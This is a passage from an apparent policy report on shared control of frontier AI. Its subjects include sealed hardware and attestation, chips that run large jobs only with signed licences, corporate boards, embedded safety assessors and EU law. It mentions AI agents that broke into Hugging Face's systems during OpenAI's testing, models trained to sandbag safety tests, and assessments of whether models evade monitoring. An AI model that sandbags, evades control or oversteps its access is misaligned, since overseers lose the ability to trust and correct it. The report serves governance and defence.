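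*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the attack takes $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes. It argues that data-centre guards are a reasonable defence against strangers, but that the guarantee depends entirely on the guards. An insider with brief access to a machine could carry out the attack.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix the problem. Intel (2025) said it still considers such physical attacks outside what its technology is meant to stop. SC Media reports that AMD has no plans for a fix either.

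A signing key stolen from one machine can endanger a model that has never been on that machine. If the release policy accepts any genuine chip of a certain type, an attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and impersonate an approved server. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as safe as the weakest chip and data centre that hold them. The keyholders should therefore approve individual machines in places they have inspected, so that an attacker would have to reach one of those machines.

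Everyone also has to trust the chip maker. The IETF (2026), an internet standards body, says in a draft that a verifier needs trusted endorsements and reference values from parties such as manufacturers. NVIDIA makes the GPU, installs its signing key and runs a service that checks the results. If NVIDIA endorsed a false key, five independent brokers might all accept the same forged evidence. Separate verifiers protect against a fault in one of them, but not against a manufacturer that lies, whether by choice or on a government's orders.

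### Taking a key back

The Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer withdraw access if conditions change. This works well for a machine that has not yet received the key, because the broker can withhold it. A machine that is already running is harder to stop, because attestation is typically a one-time check at start-up. The keyholders could require the software to request new permission after every 10,000 answers and erase the weights if it does not get it. The operator could not remove this rule without changing the measurement.

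Revocation fails once the model's key has leaked, because whoever has it can still open the old encrypted file. If someone steals a chip's signing key instead, the keyholders can stop accepting that chip, but only if they know about the theft. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has extracted its key.

### Models that need many chips

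Sealed hardware can now span several GPUs, which the largest models require, although older papers often describe it as limited to one. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 show that the company could already combine several H100-generation GPUs, but without encrypting the links between them. Its newer systems encrypt those links.

| NVIDIA hardware | GPUs in one protected group | Encrypted links between GPUs |
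|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | One, or several in a weaker mode | No |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Yes |

Protection slows the hardware only slightly. In NVIDIA's test of a model with 397 billion weights on B300 chips, it reduced output by between 1 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the number of users and the length of their requests. An eight-chip B300 server has roughly two terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each.

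The 72-GPU system entered production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, but cloud companies are still introducing the protection. In October, the cloud provider CoreWeave said only that it intended to offer the protection on the new generation of chips, starting with selected machines.

A large training run is harder to seal because it needs tens of thousands of chips, and even the 72-GPU system would be a tiny part of it. Hundreds of racks would have to attest to one another and encrypt everything they exchanged, and a weakness in any rack could expose the weights. As with a split model, a developer that first trains on ordinary machines may keep an unprotected copy.

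### A model in another country's data centre

*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a small version of this arrangement, built by the institute, a non-profit, and the company Mithril Security. It allowed a model's owner to lease the model to an untrusted borrower. The model ran on the borrower's machine, where sealed hardware hid the weights, recorded how much computing the borrower used and enforced a remote off-switch. The partners suggested that the United States could lease advanced models to allies this way. They also said their demonstration was not ready for use, partly because it ran on ordinary Intel processors and partly because of known attacks on the hardware.

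Suppose an American developer places a frontier model on a 72-GPU system in an allied country's data centre. The developer and the host government each run one key broker, and three organisations that both accept run one each. The model can run only if at least three of the five brokers release the key and renew the permission to run.

The developer could not cut the service off alone, because the other four brokers could keep renewing it. The host government could not approve new software alone, or move the model to an unlisted military site. But it could stop the model from running by switching off the machines, whatever the brokers decided.

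The host would also take a risk. The hardware that hides the weights from thieves would hide them from the host's experts too, so they could not inspect the weights for a secret loyalty to the developer. They could question the model inside the protected area before approving it, but standard tests may miss such a loyalty.

The arrangement is weakest if the host government decides to steal the model. It controls the guards and the building, and its specialists could work on the machines for months, so they could easily carry out an attack that takes an insider 15 minutes. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for verifying treaties should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' methods do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. Cameras, seals and resident inspectors could reveal tampering here, and fear of discovery might be enough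 to deter an ally.

Evidence of tampering is more useful for enforcing a promise not to train a large model than for keeping a model's weights secret. Inspectors who find a broken seal during a training run may still have weeks to stop it. If they find one on a machine that holds weights, someone may already have copied the weights. The developer should therefore send abroad only a model whose theft it could tolerate, and let the host use anything more dangerous over a network connection. The host would then have no machine to switch off or break into, and the developer could end the service at any time.

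## Chips that need several signatures to run large computations

Sealed hardware lets several parties decide where a finished model may run, but to decide whether anyone may train a larger one, they need some control over the training chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a shared start switch, for which manufacturers would modify AI chips and their software so that a large job starts only after every required party has signed it.

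A cryptographic signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. A chip that stores the public keys can therefore check signatures itself, regardless of what the data centre's owner wants. The signers might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They would vote on the riskiest jobs, which could include very large uses of a finished model as well as training runs.

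### The nuclear precedent

Sastry and colleagues compare their proposal to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which they say need several authorised people to open. Ansari compares the proposal to the two-person rule for nuclear launches. These are separate safeguards, and the proposal for AI chips combines them.

A permissive action link is a device inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, mainly because it kept weapons in Europe that an ally or a rogue officer might have seized. The lock works even against someone who has the weapon. But the lock alone doesn't require two people, since anyone who knows the whole code can open it.

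The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon, or from carrying out a critical step without a second qualified person who could spot a mistake or an unauthorised act. The rule is a procedure, so without a lock to enforce it, it depends on people following it.

A chip that checks for signatures works like the lock on a nuclear weapon, and requiring signatures from separate parties adds something like the two-person rule. But an American president can order a launch without anyone's consent, and the officers who turn the keys check only that the order is genuine. The same system in an AI company would stop a rogue engineer but not the chief executive. The proposal for AI is more ambitious because the signers would judge whether a computation should run at all, and they would have days to decide rather than the minutes a president might have.

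### One training run

Suppose a developer wants to use a site with 700,000 H100 chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take about three weeks. Three of five keyholders would have to approve the run.

In its request, the developer would state the number of operations, the chips, the kind of training data and the tests planned during the run. It should also name any existing model the run builds on. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model, typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original computation, and that developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers. A run that uses relatively little computation could therefore produce a dangerous model.

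Keyholders would approve a large computation by signing a licence. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a licence as a signed message that gives each chip an allowance of computing. When the chip starts, it searches its memory for a valid, unused licence and checks the signature. If it finds none, it reports an error and requests one. Otherwise it works normally and reduces the allowance with every tick of its clock. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, a week's allowance is about 10¹⁵ ticks.

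Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip can check a licence without contacting anyone. Once the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until it gets a new licence (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). In a version from RAND that Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The rest of a three-week run would then take years. But 700,000 chips at 1 per cent still do as much work as 7,000 at full speed, so the developer might be able to keep running some copies of a finished model.

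If each licence lasted a week, the keyholders could review tests of the partly trained model before each renewal. They could not stop the run between renewals, because a chip keeps working while its licence is valid. Petrie suggests letting chips store several licences to avoid interruptions, but each stored licence would further delay the effect of a refusal.

This simple licence also has a serious gap, because it measures how long a chip works but not what it works on. A developer could request licences for 70 experiments on 10,000 chips each, then connect all the chips and use them for one enormous run. To prevent this, the hardware has to detect when chips are working on the same job, or limit how many can work together.

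### Where to put the check

The quickest option is to put the check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, because current AI chips already have some of the necessary security hardware. But the chip's owner may use a flaw in the firmware to bypass the check.

Petrie's later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the chip's circuits. Ansari explains that each block checks licences independently and controls some circuitry that the chip needs. When the allowance runs out, the block stops that circuitry and the chip no longer works properly. If an owner disabled one block, all the others would still work.

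Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Even 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add defences against physical attacks, such as a sudden change in voltage that makes the check fail. Blocks twice as large would still use only 1 per cent of the chip's transistors, so the extra engineering may matter more than the space.

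Neither design closes the gap in the simple licence, but the most ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, might. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so it can check what the chip is doing as well as how long it works.

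Guarantee processors on different chips can also exchange signed messages. They could use these to add up the operations in a job spread over many chips, so the 70 supposed experiments would count as one run. They could then block the job if it passed a limit without the required signatures.

If someone tries to open the case, a separate system erases the secret keys inside. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep this system apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

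The rules would be in the guarantee processor's firmware. Changing them would require signatures from certain states, or from a large majority of the participating states. The processor could require a firmware update every three months, say, and block the chip if none arrived. The updates would fix security flaws, but each update would also give the signatories a chance to stop every chip by withholding their signatures.

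Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it. They are confident some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and think very strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic.

How strong the chip's protections need to be also depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid licensing to look mostly for software flaws, which current techniques can address. A well-funded criminal group might attack a few chips physically. A state could take chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of them would be impractical. He sees a greater risk that a state might plant a flaw at the factory, since that could affect every chip in a production run.

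### Limits on links between chips

A simpler way to stop a developer from combining small licences is to limit the connections between chips. Chips in an approved group, called a pod, could exchange data with each other at full speed, but only slowly with chips outside the pod. Ansari describes one proposal that would cap the slower connections at 1 gigabyte per second.

The effect depends heavily on whether this limit applies to the pod or to each chip. In ordinary training, chips regularly combine their updates to the model. For a model with a trillion weights, this might mean sending 2 terabytes out of each pod every time. If the whole pod shared 1 gigabyte per second, one exchange would take about 33 minutes, and a run with 50,000 exchanges would need over three years for them, which would prevent the run. If each of 256 chips in a pod had its own gigabyte per second, an exchange would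 take about 8 seconds and all 50,000 would take four and a half days, which would only slow the run slightly.

Both versions work less well against newer training methods that exchange data less often. A strict limit could also slow climate models and other scientific work that needs many connected chips. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would block frontier training without slowing that work.

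Limits on links between chips are still useful for deciding who needs a signature. Petrie and colleagues suggest a maximum cluster size as the only rule for small users. A university with a few hundred chips could then work without requesting signatures, and the keyholders' mistakes would delay only the largest projects.

### How close the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, relying on published research and taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings most relevant to this section follow.

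| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Several parties must sign before a training run starts | Speculative |
| Chip counts its own operations | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Technically needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative |
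| Limits on cluster size, outside the chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Inspectors visit the data centre | Deployable now |

Ansari reported that no prototype of multi-party control existed. He cited an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had the feature. If work had started in April 2026, enough chips would have it some time between late 2031 and 2034.

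*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast that laboratories could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that is roughly right, new chips will arrive too late to control the first such systems. AI could shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and data centres would have to replace millions of old ones. Until then, keyholders would have to rely on firmware, cloud providers and inspectors.

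Ansari's ratings do not account for NVIDIA's 72-GPU protected systems. A developer could use one to prove, through attestation, that its training software checks for three signatures. But this would only make a voluntary promise easier to verify, because the same chips would also run software without the check.

### What American law would require

The United States is close to passing a chip security law, but it is about smuggling. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act will probably become law soon, because Congress has passed a defence bill every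 year for half a century.

Eastland expects the Chip Security Act to make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An earlier version would also have told the department to study ways of checking a chip's work, slowing the chip or switching it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

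*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, moves away from this. It states that the section does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Companies could comply by regularly inspecting their stock, or by using signals that show roughly where a chip is.

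So if the final law resembles the June text, it will do almost nothing to stop an American developer from training a model in the United States without anyone else's approval. It might still help indirectly, because keyholders who wanted to license large runs would need to know where the chips were, and the law would create a partial record of the chips abroad.

NVIDIA has already begun tracking some AI chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips must use its location software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, or about 0.5 per cent of the estimated 20 million AI chips in the world. NVIDIA has not disclosed any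 penalties for customers who refuse to use it.

### NVIDIA's objections

NVIDIA is willing to track chips but strongly opposes disabling them remotely. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in off-switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also noted that NVIDIA's GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic systems, where a sudden shutdown could be dangerous.

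The company's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993. The government planned to keep a way to decrypt users' messages, but researchers found serious flaws and the project failed. It is a warning for shared control because the government meant to split each chip's decryption key between two agencies, and many people still distrusted the arrangement since both agencies belonged to the same government.

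NVIDIA's argument is strongest against a secret switch that one party controls. A public design that needs several signatures avoids the secrecy and makes a single stolen key much less useful. But a flaw in the signature check could still let an attacker stop every chip of that type at once. The danger to hospitals and radar is easier to reduce, because a rule for very large clusters need not apply to the chips in a scanner.

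NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to oppose controls that might put off foreign buyers. In March 2026 an industry group to which it belongs called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, said that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment on his account. This is some reason to be sceptical when the industry calls a control impossible, but tracking a chip is much easier than securely disabling one.

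### When a keyholder does not answer

Ansari lists an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of multi-party control. In an office procedure, the parties could agree that silence counts as consent. That rule is unsafe for a chip, because the data centre's owner controls the chip's network connection and could block a refusal. The chip therefore has to stop unless it receives enough signatures, which means a signatory who is ill has the same effect as one who refuses.

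Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they could restart a stopped run from the latest copy, but stopping would still be expensive. If a site costs $35 billion and its owner spreads that cost over five years, each idle day wastes about $19 million. A keyholder who could cause that loss by not signing would have considerable bargaining power.

Suppose each of five keyholders independently misses 5 per cent of deadlines, and a nine-month run needs 39 weekly renewals. If all five must sign, about nine renewals will fail. If any three are enough, there is a 4 per cent chance that any renewal will fail during the run. Each keyholder could also name a deputy, and the deadline could fall several days before the old licence expires. A deputy should be as independent of the developer as the keyholder is, or the developer might wait until the keyholder is away and ask the deputy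 to sign instead.

These measures deal with accidents, but if three keyholders stay silent on purpose, the run stops just as if they had voted against it. Keyholders who stay silent should have to give a reason, and there should be a way to replace those who repeatedly fail to answer.

### How to judge a secret run

Developers will not want competitors or foreign governments to learn their methods, so Sastry and colleagues suggest carefully limiting what the keyholders see. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might prove that a run will stay below a certain number of operations without disclosing the exact number or the model's design.

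FlexHEG could provide similar evidence from the hardware. The guarantee processors could confirm how much computing a run had used, or that the developer had run a particular safety test on a model and obtained a particular score. The keyholders would learn the result without seeing the model's weights.

Signers may learn little about the danger even from a true statement of a computation's size, because the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial limit, which the 700,000-chip site could reach in ten hours. They want experts to revise the limit regularly, using tests of what models trained with less computing can do.

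Safety tests are more informative, but Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Detecting this is an unsolved problem. Hardware also has no way to detect what someone will do with an answer, since the same search for software flaws could help an engineer repair a system or a criminal break into it.

The keyholders would learn most when renewing their approval, because they could then test a partly trained model. They could approve the first week of the run fairly easily and demand stronger evidence later. At least some of them would need technical staff who could question the developer's engineers confidentially. Otherwise they would be relying on little more than the developer's own description of the run.

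### Who holds the signing keys

Replacing a private key when its holder loses it or leaves, or when someone steals it, is harder than issuing one. Petrie's embedded blocks store the public key in permanent memory, which protects it from tampering but also prevents anyone from changing it after the chip leaves the factory. Anyone who stole the matching private key could sign licences for that chip for the rest of its life.

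With secret sharing, the keyholders could split one private key so that any three of them could sign together. They could then replace a member by issuing new shares, without changing the chip. But if three current shares leaked, whoever obtained them could forge licences for every chip with the matching public key.

Putting the keys in firmware makes them easier to replace, but whoever can sign firmware updates could remove the signature check. On current AI chips, that is normally the manufacturer. If NVIDIA could update the firmware alone, the five keyholders would control the chips only until NVIDIA decided to remove the check or the American government ordered it to. Updates to the check should therefore need several signatures too, as they would in the FlexHEG proposal.

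A manufacturer could also produce a batch of chips with an extra public key or without the signature check. Petrie and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor the factories and take sample chips apart to compare them with the published design.

### Could the off-switch become a target or a weapon?

Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or AI systems pursuing goals of their own, could misuse a mechanism for disabling chips. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker could slow the whole site to 1 per cent without stealing a key, by keeping any three keyholders offline until the licences expired. Longer licences would give the keyholders more time to recover, but would also make them wait longer to stop a dangerous run.

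The keyholders can avoid some of this conflict by licensing training and everyday use differently. A training run can pause for a few days without endangering anyone, so it could have short licences. A system that helps run a hospital could have year-long licences, or need none. But chips with long licences must not be able to join a large training run, so this again depends on recognising what job the chips are doing or limiting the links between them.

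Fear that an off-switch could be used as a weapon is already causing trouble, although NVIDIA denies that its chips contain one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned the company in the summer of 2025 over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) warned that an American agency might one day disable hardware remotely. CGTN has an obvious political interest in saying so, but a government that relied on foreign chips would be right to worry about a switch that only Washington controlled.

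Ansari considers this political objection harder to overcome than the technical problems of remote disabling. Requiring several governments to agree would weaken the objection, because no government could use the switch alone. This requirement wouldn't help a country whose rivals held enough keys to refuse it a licence. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among their possible basic rules, and such a rule could protect ordinary uses even from a hostile majority of keyholders. The keyholders would have to choose these uses carefully, since they could not later forbid one that turned out to be dangerous.

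States that make advanced chips could also leave the arrangement by producing chips without the signature check. Building up a large supply would take time and might be visible, so the other states would have some warning. States that only buy chips could not leave this way, so chipmaking states would have an advantage even if every state's signature counted equally.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a version of FlexHEG that checks how people use chips but cannot block anything. It would give no government a new way to switch off another's computers, but a developer could ignore a refusal and carry on. Because a large run takes weeks, a government that learned of this on the first day could still stop a company within its borders by cutting off the site's electricity. It could not do that to another state.

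## Boards, assessors and regulators, and which of them can stop a company

No AI chip yet requires signatures from several parties, so stopping an AI company still depends on people such as directors, outside assessors and officials. Their titles don't reliably show how much power they have. Some assessors who are called independent need the company's approval to publish anything, and a little-known committee may be able to halt a release.

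### Four powers

A body has the power to be informed if the company must give it certain information, even when managers would rather not. It has the power to publish if it can make its findings public without the company's consent. It has the power to delay if it can hold up an act for a fixed time, after which the act goes ahead unless someone else stops it. It has the power to refuse, or veto, if the act cannot go ahead without its approval and the people it checks cannot overrule it.

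Only the power to refuse permission can stop a company that is determined to go ahead, but the power to be informed and the power to publish can still matter. A director who learns of a three-week training run on its first day has time to get it stopped, and a company may drop a plan if publicity would embarrass it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale. It has no vote on other shareholder matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust therefore cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

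The trust has power over who runs the company, but no veto over any particular act. To stop a training run, the trustees would have to find out about it, then persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them with people willing to give the order. That could be quick enough to interrupt a long run, but probably not to prevent a release planned for the next morning.

The seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' support, but not a company whose founders and employees agree to overrule it.

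The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

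### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer power to stop a release. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to reorganise in October 2025 on several conditions. One was that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, including halting a release that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

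At the time of the reorganisation, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. The foundation's other directors, including Altman, sat on both. Altman was therefore a member of the board that could remove the committee, though he could not remove it alone. That November, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, so outsiders cannot judge how readily it uses its veto.

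The conditions also describe the veto as a power over releases. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal training and testing, before there was any release to halt. To prevent a similar incident, a committee would also need a veto over large training runs and risky tests.

Directors can only act on what they know, and much of that comes from the managers they oversee. An internal audit team can help by checking whether the company's controls work and reporting to the directors instead of to those managers. Jonas Schuett makes this case in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Such a team might discover that a company's two-person rule had failed a dozen times in a month. But it would normally have the power only to get information, not to stop the company, and the directors would decide what to do.

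### The joint board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a Deployment Safety Board with members from both companies. Neither company could release a model above a certain level of capability without the board's approval.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose reported this in the *New York Times* in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

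OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had told them the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

Microsoft could skip the approval because it already had the model and could run it on its own servers. The two companies had written the veto into a procedure, but no software enforced it. If they had split the model's decryption key between them, Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to load the model. That still would not have protected the public from a release both companies wanted, because no outsider had a vote.

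In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The panel's verdict would have affected how long Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue and kept its rights to OpenAI's research, but it would not have stopped a release. The companies amended their agreement in April 2026 so that the payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, which seems to have left the panel with little to decide.

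### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside safety assessors work inside AI companies, as government examiners do in large American banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law, replied that the examiners have far more power. They can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. The assessors Amodei proposed could only investigate and report. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises her comments from a CNBC report.

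Later that month, Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), left many details unsettled. In October, Anthropic announced a fuller arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly criticise a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

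These terms were new. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR. Anthropic still had the right to block the review's publication or redact anything in it, though it redacted nothing. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions.

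OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each a separate scope. METR's, for example, includes OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI may ask the assessors to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
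| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Its findings, without approval | Narrowly defined confidential details |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | Potentially everything |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Its own report | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to evade control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports | Confidential evidence |
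| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | A report on released models | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from the work | Confidential information |

None of these assessors can stop or delay a release or a training run. Under these agreements, only OpenAI may ask for a delay, and only to the assessors' reports.

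The restrictions can also affect what assessors learn. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

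In September, Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access." Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

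Employees may hesitate to speak even when OpenAI allows it. Mowshowitz reports that the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for the stated reason that they had improperly shared information with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, the researchers' colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

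Transluce has the unusual right to give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce has no veto itself, but the committee would not have to rely on managers to pass on bad news. This is probably the most useful term in any of OpenAI's four agreements, although the committee could still ignore the findings.

### What a critical report can change

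METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what publication achieves. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. By then the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, had been on sale for months.

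A second disagreement followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this opinion, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

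The public also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

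Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the details, but a weaker one to showing them to a regulator or a second assessor bound to secrecy.

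Assessors' reports can change what a company does. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The company had little reason to resist this change, since monitoring a run costs far less than cancelling one. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, said that assessors can force a company to make an informed decision but have no veto.

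### What the law requires before a release

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report, generally before they put a model on the market.

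The AI Office doesn't have to approve that report, so the developer can go ahead once it has sent the report. The Commission can step in later. Since August 2026 it has been able to order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and to fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a second approval in its rules for certain uses of AI. A company may need a certificate from an approved testing body before selling some biometric systems, such as face recognition. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027, and they would apply to the biometric product, not the frontier model inside it.

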